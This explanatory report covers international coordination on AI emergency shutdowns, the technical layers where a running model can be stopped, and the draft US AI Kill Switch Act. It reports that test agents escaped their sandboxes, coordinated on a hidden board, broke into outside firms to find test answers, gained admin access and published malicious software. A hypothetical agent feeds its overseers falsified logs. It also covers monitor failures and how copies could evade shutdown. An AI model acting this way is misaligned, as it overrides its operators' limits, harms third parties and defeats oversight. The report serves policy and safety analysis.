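# International coordination on AI emergency shutdown, and the risk of concentrating control over AI

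## What an AI emergency shutdown is and why it crosses borders

An AI emergency shutdown means rapidly stopping a particular AI system, service or data centre in response to an incident. The incident may be a cyberattack that the system is carrying out, a newly found way to misuse it, or a loss of control, in which the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The subject became a higher political priority in the summer of 2026, when the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations.

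The debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Legislators and newspapers usually speak of a "kill switch", although no physical switch exists. *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), from the German broadcaster DW, explains that a company would have to disable or throttle multiple technical processes. Those processes run on many machines, often in several countries.

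### What there is to stop

To train a frontier model, a developer feeds an enormous amount of text, images and other data through a network of simple computing nodes, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the network performs well. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was written by more than 100 experts. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips and the data centres that house them are usually called compute.

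Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, which are the strengths of all those connections. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Running it to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

Training a model is slow and expensive, but copying its weights is quick and cheap, so a company can install the same model in data centres on several continents. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, which Anthropic develops in the United States, through their cloud services. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Canada, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia among the places where a customer can have it run. Anthropic's *Data residency* says that inference may happen in any available geography by default, and that keeping it inside the United States costs 10% more. AWS,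 Amazon's cloud business, has a comparable setting that can send a request to any of its commercial regions worldwide. Users are spread across even more places, and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists well over a hundred countries, including Egypt. A clerk in Cairo may therefore get an answer from an American model running in a data centre in Asia, without the clerk or the Egyptian government knowing which one.

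A government can contact the companies that hold Claude's weights, but some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall the copies or switch them off. The *International AI Safety Report* describes real benefits of open-weight models for research and for users with few resources, but the developer's inability to disable copies is close to a hard limit on an emergency shutdown.

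### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with reduced safeguards and in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI gave a fuller account in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents, which are copies of a model working on tasks on their own, had exploited flaws in OpenAI's internal software to reach the internet. They left one another messages on an improvised board and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

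The dates of this incident are more useful to anyone designing a shutdown than the details of the hacking. In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what that activity meant, so they blocked one route, rebuilt the software and let the tests resume. By 11 July, agents were executing commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. OpenAI began to stop the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert. It had not acted in the previous eight days because it did not know there was anything to stop, and neither of its accounts describes any difficulty in stopping the runs once it had decided to.

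Whether this was a loss of control depends on how strictly one defines the term. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves it for systems that are outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in February 2026 it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. The July agents did not meet this definition, because there was a fairly short path to regaining control once somebody looked. But they acted against OpenAI's intentions for days, and on the day of the alert they gained administrator access to one of the company's own computing clusters.

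According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then began reviewing its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Among 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In one incident, the model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment of an outside firm, Irregular, had left the connection open.

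Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had found a fourth incident, from January, and concluded instead that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A model's own restraint is a poor substitute for an outside means of stopping it. One model broke off its attack when it recognised a real target, but when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the same episode, it kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

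The remaining disclosures came more slowly. Meta confirmed its incident in early August. The company said that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service after Irregular inadvertently gave the model internet access (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed only on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google had known since the end of July. It felt that the matter did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026).

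Another case has already involved two countries. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI was operating Claude Mythos 5, a model developed by the American company Anthropic.

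### Four acts under one name

In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. In the same week, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), news emerged that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The two positions are compatible because they concern different things. The bill's sponsors wanted a way to stop a model that has gone wrong, while foreign governments feared that Washington could take away a service they rely on. People also use "kill switch" for two slower measures, a pause in training and a lasting halt.

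An emergency shutdown is the quickest of the four acts and has the narrowest target. OpenAI carried one out when it stopped its test runs, then deactivated and encrypted its research model and closed off researchers' access. Nearly all the disruption fell on OpenAI, because the model had no customers. If a model in public service were shut down, most of the disruption would fall on its users. Anthropic says Claude's customers include Norges Bank Investment Management, which handles 1.7 trillion dollars in assets; the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, which cut the time it spends on regulatory documents by 90 per cent; and the European Parliament, which uses Claude to open up an archive of 2.1 million documents. A worldwide shutdown of Claude would disrupt all three at once, wherever the fault lay, without any of them having a say in the decision.

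An access cut-off denies some users a service that keeps running for others. Anthropic has long barred use of its products from certain regions, including China. In September 2025 it tightened the rules because companies from those regions had kept their access through subsidiaries elsewhere, as it explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The provider loses the excluded users' fees, but everyone else carries on as before. A cut-off can make sense as a safety measure when the danger lies in what particular users would do with the system, but it doesn't stop a system that is itself dangerous.

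A pause in training stops work on the next model but leaves the current ones in service, so customers hardly notice it at first. OpenAI delayed some of its frontier training runs after the July incident. During a pause, the developer's chips sit idle and it loses ground to rivals that keep training, which gives any single company a reason to keep its pauses short. Anthropic has said that it supports pacing frontier development in a coordinated and verifiable way because safety and security research needs time to keep up with what models can do.

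A halt goes much further. It is a lasting, agreed stop to frontier AI development across many states. Advocates call the technical, legal and institutional means to carry one out on demand an "off switch". No halt has ever taken place. It would not necessarily turn anything off, since states could agree to stop building new models but let people keep using the old ones. Of the four measures, a halt would cause the most widespread losses and the hardest to measure, because many of them would be benefits that never arrive. The *International AI Safety Report* describes AI as already useful in healthcare, scientific research and education, though its use varies widely around the world. Countries that have benefited little so far would mainly give up future gains. Developers and their investors would face more immediate losses and would presumably object.

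### Reach and power

One state cannot by itself stop an AI system that also runs in other countries. Suppose the German authorities decide that a foreign model running in Frankfurt has become dangerous. They can order the data centre there to stop running it. But if the provider routes requests globally, data centres abroad would take over the work, and people in Germany could still use the model unless the authorities found a way to block access to it.

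The developer's home state is in a much stronger position because it can give its order to the company. The United States did this in June 2026, when an order took two Anthropic models offline worldwide. But such an order works only on models the company controls, not on stolen or published weights or a comparable model from a developer abroad. This gap may soon widen. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach capabilities comparable to those of the models in the July incident.

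The other problem appears when the power to stop a system reaches everywhere. A provider that can refuse every request can usually also refuse requests from one country, so much of the machinery for an emergency shutdown can also be used to cut off a country's access. A government with authority over the provider may not even have to order a cut-off to gain influence. If a foreign ministry, a central bank and half the hospitals in a country run on a model that another state can switch off, the possibility alone will affect negotiations unrelated to AI. The dependent country also cannot easily check whether a given stop answers a real danger, because the developer holds the evidence and may withhold it, as Google did when it kept quiet about its own incidents for seven weeks.

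Reducing one of these two problems tends to make the other worse. If control stays spread among many states and companies, no single government can cut off the rest, but a dangerous system may keep running somewhere. A single shutdown order that covered more data centres, copies and developers would leave the system fewer places to run, but it would also give more power to whoever could issue it.

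## Where a running AI system can be stopped

A request to an AI model passes through several layers, and someone can interrupt it at each of them. The user signs in to an account, and the user's software sends the request through a programming interface (API) to the model service, the set of programs that keeps the model loaded and ready. The request and the answer travel over a network. The calculation happens on chips in a data centre, which runs on electricity.

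In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) call such layers "intervention levels". Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical means to carry out a stop there and may be neither the model's developer nor the owner of the technology. A stop can be narrow or broad at any level. On the network, an engineer can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, a technician can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

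Broader stops do more collateral damage, so whoever gives the order should look for the least disruptive mechanism that would halt the incident. They also have to find out where the incident is coming from, who owns the mechanism, how to reach the owner and how to check afterwards that the stop worked. It took days just to find the origin of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Accounts, interfaces and the model service

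The narrowest stop ends one session or suspends one account. The provider can do this, and in some products the business customer can too. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which is owned by the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The product then blocks the credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, that the agent needs to continue.

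Hardly anyone else notices a stop of this kind, but it fails if the user or the agent has another way in. A person can open a new account, and an agent may hold credentials that no human knows about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, points out that agents in tests have already acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

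A stop at the programming interface affects more people, because one customer's access key may serve a product with thousands of users. The provider can revoke the key, restrict what the customer may do with it, or block a particular harness, the software that lets a model use tools such as a web browser. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest restrictions like these against a malicious customer of a commercial model. But a popular model has several interfaces. Closing Anthropic's own interface would not by itself close the ones through which Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude.

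The developer can also withdraw the model from service altogether, which cuts off every user, including those who had nothing to do with the incident. Replacing it with an older version reduces the disruption. Withdrawal does not stop copies already running on machines that the developer does not control.

A stop at any of these levels can take effect within minutes of the decision. Most of the delay comes earlier, while people notice the problem and agree that it is serious. OpenAI has changed its procedure accordingly since the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work, and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The responders must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in early July doubt did not lead to a pause. OpenAI told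 Axios that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would have been over a week before the company began to stop the tests.

OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight. Anthropic's results are less encouraging. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026, the company described testing its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught half of them. A 30-minute rule does not help against attacks that raise no alarm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

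Even a correct alarm may not lead to a shutdown. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by the American research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Shutting down a model also costs its owner money and sets it back against competitors. Michael Vermeer, a senior scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that companies have incentives not to use a switch, even where building one is trivial.

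### The network, the chips and the building

Staff on site can very quickly cut a cluster of machines off from the network. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer told Hall about a stop at a single site. This prevents the model from reaching anything outside but leaves it running, which may help investigators who want to see what it was doing. It also cuts off other customers who use the same connection.

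This is much harder if the people on site will not cooperate. The authorities then have to turn to the companies that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet and the owner of the building. Colgan and colleagues warn that blocking every path requires reaching many private parties, and that any path the authorities miss is a problem. At OpenAI in July, blocking one of the agents' routes to the internet was not enough to contain them.

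Whoever operates the machines, often a cloud provider, can also switch off individual chips. This interrupts only the work on those chips, but the operator has to know which ones to switch off. A large model runs across many chips at once, and a busy service keeps many copies of it loaded, so switching off a few chips just sends requests to other machines. Some engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates the technological readiness of such hardware controls as low.

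The operator of a data centre can shut down a hall or the whole building without knowing which chips the AI system is running on. This also cuts off every other tenant there, which in a commercial data centre could include a bank or a hospital's booking system. The shutdown fails if the operator refuses or can't be reached, or if the AI system has compromised the operator's controls. A court order could overcome a refusal, but it would take time.

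To stop a running system, it also helps to know which building to shut down. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run a dangerous system to be more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

### Cutting the electricity

The last of these layers is electrical power, which is what people have in mind when they ask why we couldn't just pull the plug. Colgan and colleagues rank cutting power last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently cut an AI system's power both quickly and legally.

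The scenario involves a moderately dangerous AI system running on hardware that somebody can identify. It excludes emergencies that threaten civilisation, because officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles to a shutdown in those cases. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a frontier model, trains the model further for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the model's developer no control over the agent or its hardware.

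Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so no complete list of its access exists. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It also sends the firm falsified logs throughout, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

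Each detail rules out a less drastic option, because the developer cannot withdraw a model it does not operate and nobody can revoke credentials that have not been listed. Colgan and colleagues argue that a government would generally resort to cutting the power if the developer was unwilling or unable to act, if the system had turned the developer's own tools against it, or if people could not agree quickly enough that control was lost. A capable system could cause all of these conditions by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. They might therefore occur together, and multiplying their separate probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of that.

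The study identifies five problems that could undermine an order to cut the power, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power on site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. In the scenario, locating the agent would mean tracing it from hundreds of victims to specific leased machines while its logs pointed elsewhere.

American grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Heatmap's report on the study, *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), describes this as the main obstacle. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues still regard the courts as the realistic route when private firms refuse to act, and the grid as "at best a weak backstop".

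Backup power is a physical obstacle that legal reform would not remove. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running, probably those in July 2024 and July 2026 in Northern Virginia, which has the world's highest concentration of data centres. In 2024, according to Quartz (2026), a single piece of equipment failed on a transmission line, and 60 data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to their backup generators together. The grid operator, PJM, and the local utility had to act quickly to prevent widespread blackouts.

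The 2026 event was at least twice as large. According to PJM figures reported by Syzov (2026), a power line failed near Washington, and about 3.1 gigawatts of demand disappeared from the grid in roughly 30 seconds as data centres switched to backup power. At the peak, PJM had 3.49 gigawatts more electricity than it needed, and the grid took another 11 minutes to settle. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM* (2026) later put the lost demand at roughly 3.8 gigawatts, the largest such disconnection in PJM's history.

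These data centres' own equipment disconnected them from the grid, without an order from anyone, to protect them from a disturbance. It cut off grid power in seconds, as a government shutdown order would aim to do, but the computers kept running. The US Energy Department relied on this ability to run without the grid in early July 2026, when it told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave and leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Generators run out of fuel, so cutting the grid connection and blocking fuel deliveries would presumably stop the computers eventually, but a fast-moving agent would have that time to go elsewhere.

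The Virginia events also suggest what the collateral damage might be. A grid has to keep supply and demand almost exactly in balance, and a sudden loss of demand can push up the voltage until protective equipment disconnects other customers. In 2026 the lost load was about 3% of PJM's total. The disturbance reached as far as Chicago and lights flickered across the region, but there was no blackout. PJM could probably cope with the loss of one ordinary data centre, but disconnecting a whole cluster would be dangerous unless the operator did it in stages.

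Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects regulators to soon require data centres to stay connected through minor faults. Such rules would protect the grid from accidental disconnections, but data centres would still have their generators if someone disconnected them deliberately.

Some of the largest new sites may not depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of 59 data centres, totalling about 90 gigawatts, that plan to generate power on site. A smaller group is planned to run mostly without the grid. Pomerantz's *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (2026) reports that Amazon is developing a gas-powered, off-grid site of 7.6 gigawatts in West Texas, and that Microsoft is developing one of about 2 gigawatts some 30 miles away. An order to a utility would have no effect on such sites, so a government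 would have to go to the owner or the gas supplier.

Colgan and colleagues show that officials who plan to cut the power as a last resort are relying on a measure that would probably fail. Their findings don't show that a rogue system would be unstoppable, because the study covers only American authority over places where models run and leaves out the controls inside the model service.

### A model on its developer's own servers

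Suppose a coding agent running on its American developer's own servers for a paying customer begins to break into other companies' computers. The developer's monitor raises an alarm, and a responder ends the session and revokes the agent's credentials. If the same behaviour then turns up in other accounts, the fault probably lies in the model. The developer can block the model's tools at the programming interface, so that it still answers questions but can no longer run commands. It can also replace the model with an older version.

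Stopping an agent is harder when it has gained administrator access to the cluster it runs on, as happened at OpenAI in July. The staff can then no longer fully trust their software controls, so they have to disconnect the cluster from the network or switch off the machines by hand. They would hardly ever need to cut the building's power.

The developer can do all of this without help from foreign governments, even if some of its servers are abroad, because it controls them all. Customers in other countries still lose the service. Their governments may also have to deal with harm the model has already caused, which stopping it does not undo. For example, stopping the Claude model that published a malicious software package would not have removed the package from the systems that had already downloaded it.

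Vermeer believes local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen so far. That seems right if the developer notices the problem and is willing to act. If the developer refuses, its home government needs the legal authority to compel it.

### Copied weights in three countries

Suppose thieves copy the same model's weights and run them on machines rented from four cloud providers, two in the United States, one in Germany and one in Malaysia. The developer's controls cannot stop these copies, because they do not use its accounts, interface or servers. Withdrawing the model would cut off the developer's paying customers and leave the stolen copies running.

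The best remaining way to stop the system is through the thieves' customer account with each cloud provider. To find the accounts, investigators would start from the internet addresses behind the attacks. Each address leads to a provider, whose records show who rented the machine. American investigators can seek those records from the two American providers. Companies abroad hold the records for the machines in Germany and Malaysia, so investigators need foreign help at this step, before anything has been switched off.

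An American cloud company with a data centre in Germany may be able to look up the customer and close the account from its headquarters. If the provider is locally owned, the chips, the building and the electricity are under local control too, and the Americans have to persuade the provider or ask its government to act. They could have American networks refuse traffic from the German and Malaysian addresses, but the copies could still attack everyone else and might reach American targets through machines in other countries.

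The governments would also have to agree on the timing. If the two American providers close the thieves' accounts on Monday and the others follow on Thursday, the thieves have three days to move the weights elsewhere. The same applies if an AI agent has made the copies itself. Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

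In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues list further measures for a system that has spread like this. The first is to track it down, by its internet addresses or perhaps by recognising text it has written. The system may occupy a few data centres that are easy to locate. But if many copies are running on personal computers or on a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, finding them all could be "effectively impossible".

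Other measures would slow the spread. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance platforms could check that each customer is a real, identifiable person, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent machines, move money or hire help. Companies could look for weaknesses in their own software before a rogue system finds them, and governments could ask the public not to cooperate with such a system. Barnett and colleagues also want circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, which would keep one failure from setting off others but would not stop the AI system. Most of these measures can be prepared in advance and do not depend on finding every copy, so they are more promising than anything a government could improvise during an incident.

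Barnett and colleagues suggest research into last-resort measures: shutting down parts of the electrical grid, using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, and deploying pervasive cyber weapons. They are unsure whether any of these would be technically feasible against a system that had spread widely beyond data centres. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI programs that would hunt down the rogue one. One state could in principle launch any of these alone and at short notice, but a pulse or a global internet shutdown would also affect people in countries that had not agreed to it. Vermeer told Hall that doing any of this on a global scale would be "almost impossible".

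### Why nobody can recall open weights

The thieves in the example had to rent machines under some name, and the police of three countries had a reason to look for them. With an open-weight model, thousands of people hold copies lawfully. Once downloaded, the model can run without contacting the developer, so the developer has no account to suspend and no connection through which to send a stop command. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can remove the file from its site, but existing copies remain, and any holder can upload one elsewhere.

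Every layer described above also works only on a system that is running. A copy stored on an unplugged disk uses no cloud account, sends no traffic and draws no power. Even if all governments shut down every running copy of a model at the same time, someone with a stored copy could start it again the next day.

The largest open-weight models need a lot of compute, which gives governments some leverage over the cloud providers and data centres that run them. To stop a dangerous use, a provider would have to find out which customers were running the model and tell the dangerous use from the ordinary ones. Blocking the model for everyone would cut off every lawful business that relies on it. Governments don't have this leverage over smaller models, which run on personal computers. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer hardware as low in readiness.

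The remaining options apply before a model is published. Barnett and colleagues consider the technology ready for limiting the release of high-risk models and for keeping a model behind a controlled service. They give low ratings to two technical alternatives, models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

Limits on release have a drawback for users of open-weight models. A hospital that runs such a model on its own machines can keep using it even if the developer, or the developer's government, wants it to stop. If the hospital had to switch to a controlled service, a dangerous model would be easier to stop, but someone outside the hospital could also cut off its access.

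## National laws that would let governments order a shutdown

The United States has no statute written to force AI developers to shut down their own systems. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls instead. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) recounts the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the federal government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide such a framework.

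Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it lapses and someone has to reintroduce it. Its prospects in the House might improve then, because Democrats will control the chamber and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post. He also plans to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year, as Saxena (2026) reports in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*.

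### Whom the Act would cover

Lieu's office published the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as a draft dated 13 July. The main thresholds, deadlines and penalties that Broadband Breakfast gives for the introduced bill match those in the draft.

The draft covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product built on one, and offers it to third parties through a programming interface or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

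The Act could also cover cloud providers that resell other developers' models, because it does not require a company to have trained the system itself. But the revenue test counts only past revenue, so a new developer could spend a billion dollars on training, release its model in March and not be covered until at least the following January.

The mid-sized firm that loses control of its agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario would probably earn too little to be covered by the draft. The model's original developer would be covered but could not stop the agent. A developer that only publishes weights is probably not covered either, since it runs no service and earns nothing from the downloads. Lieu spoke of "advanced closed-weight models" when he argued in August that Congress had to act this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

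The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could close some of these gaps through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, without going back to Congress. CISA would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering factors such as what the systems can do and how developers distribute the weights. Lieu favours this approach for AI law in general. On 1 December he said Congress should set broad standards and let agencies carry them out, because specific requirements might need revisiting as the technology changes.

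CISA's rules would also require each covered company to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, CISA would have to consider less drastic measures too, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to an older version.

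### What counts as an incident

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds. In the first, the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the third, it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage by doing something its developer or operator did not intend. The fourth is a loss of control, which the draft defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

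The draft requires harm only for unintended conduct, and its definition of loss of control is much looser than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. The draft's examples are serious, such as a system lifting its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission. But the general wording could also cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. DHS would have wide discretion over which of these events to treat as emergencies.

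DHS might also hear about incidents late, because a company would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. In July OpenAI took eight days to notice that its agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and under this rule it could then have waited another 15 days to report it. DHS would need another source of information to step in during an attack.

The emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred, so it may not cover a danger that has been found but not yet exploited. The June export order responded to such a danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Lieu's office presented the bill as a remedy for both the June and July cases,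 but it is hard to see which covered incident DHS could have named in June. The draft mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in its instructions for CISA's rules.

### The order, the appeal and the fines

The Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could stop a system for everyone or suspend a single account.

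The company would have to carry out three further steps as soon as practicable:

1. preserve the model weights and the telemetry, the records that the system generates as it runs;
2. tell operators and users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them;
3. confirm to DHS that it has carried out the order.

DHS would then verify this through an audit, telemetry or an on-site inspection, and report the reasons for the order to Congress. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence intact and allows the system to be restarted. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one once the danger has passed.

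A company that objected could petition DHS within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not reply within five days, the petition would count as refused. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order, provided it filed within 60 days. The draft does not require the company to petition DHS first, and it sets no deadline for the court. Only the company could use these procedures, so a bank or hospital that relied on the model could not contest the order under the Act.

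Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The larger fine could reach $7.3 billion over a year, almost fifteen times what a company that only just meets the revenue test earns from the system. But a developer that earns more than that each year from one system might lose less by paying the fine than by switching the system off. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue. A developer would find a court injunction much harder than a fine to treat as a business expense.

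### Incidents that begin in a test

The bill does not clearly cover any of the incidents that made it urgent, because the OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google models were all being tested at the time, and the draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers might run fewer such tests if they had to report every alarming result to the government.

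How far it extends is debatable. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. DHS could say that OpenAI's test stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet, so the break-in happened outside the test. OpenAI could reply that the models were still working on the test's tasks. The company had already told the public that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation".

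CISA could not settle this by rule under the draft, because its annual updates would cover the definitions of companies and systems but not the definition of an incident. Roll Call, however, reports that CISA would also decide which security incidents to include. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment.

The requirement that a company offer its system to third parties creates another gap. According to Roll Call, the agent that attacked Hugging Face combined one of OpenAI's GPT models with an unreleased OpenAI model. The unreleased model had no customers and earned no revenue, so on a strict reading, DHS could have ordered OpenAI to stop the first model but not the second. A developer may use a new model for its own research for months before selling it, and DHS would have no authority over it during that time unless CISA widened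 the definition.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal website Lawfare, that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off, and when a shutdown would be justified.

The Act names a decision-maker, so the difficulty is more about trust than clarity. The Secretary and the two officials whom the Secretary must consult all serve at the president's pleasure. A company that had fallen out with the White House would have reason to worry about an order that takes effect before any judge has seen it. The draft offers a range of options for what to shut off and requires the response to be proportionate, which is reasonable for a law that has to cover incidents nobody can foresee.

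The draft is weakest on when a shutdown is justified. The Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred, but the draft sets no standard of proof. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that refineries and chemical plants have long used emergency shutdown systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers can decide in advance what pressure or temperature is dangerous. Nobody has a comparable way to measure an AI system's unintended goals, so the decision would rest on an official's reading of logs that the company supplied and that the system might have falsified.

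The sponsors had made their case in July, three months before the Lawfare article. Lieu said the federal government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and his office said a graduated response would match the government's tools to the severity of the incident. This answers the question about what to shut off better than the question about evidence. Lieu's office also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but people can support that requirement without having a view on which official should be able to order a shutdown.

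Other critics object to the switch itself. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece in CyberScoop, argues that mandatory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was a 1990s American proposal for encryption hardware that the government could have unlocked with spare keys. Attackers would certainly like to control a mechanism that can stop a model hospitals depend on. But the comparison is loose, because the Act gives the government no key. DHS would send an order, and the company would carry it out with its own controls, many of which it needs anyway to suspend abusive customers.

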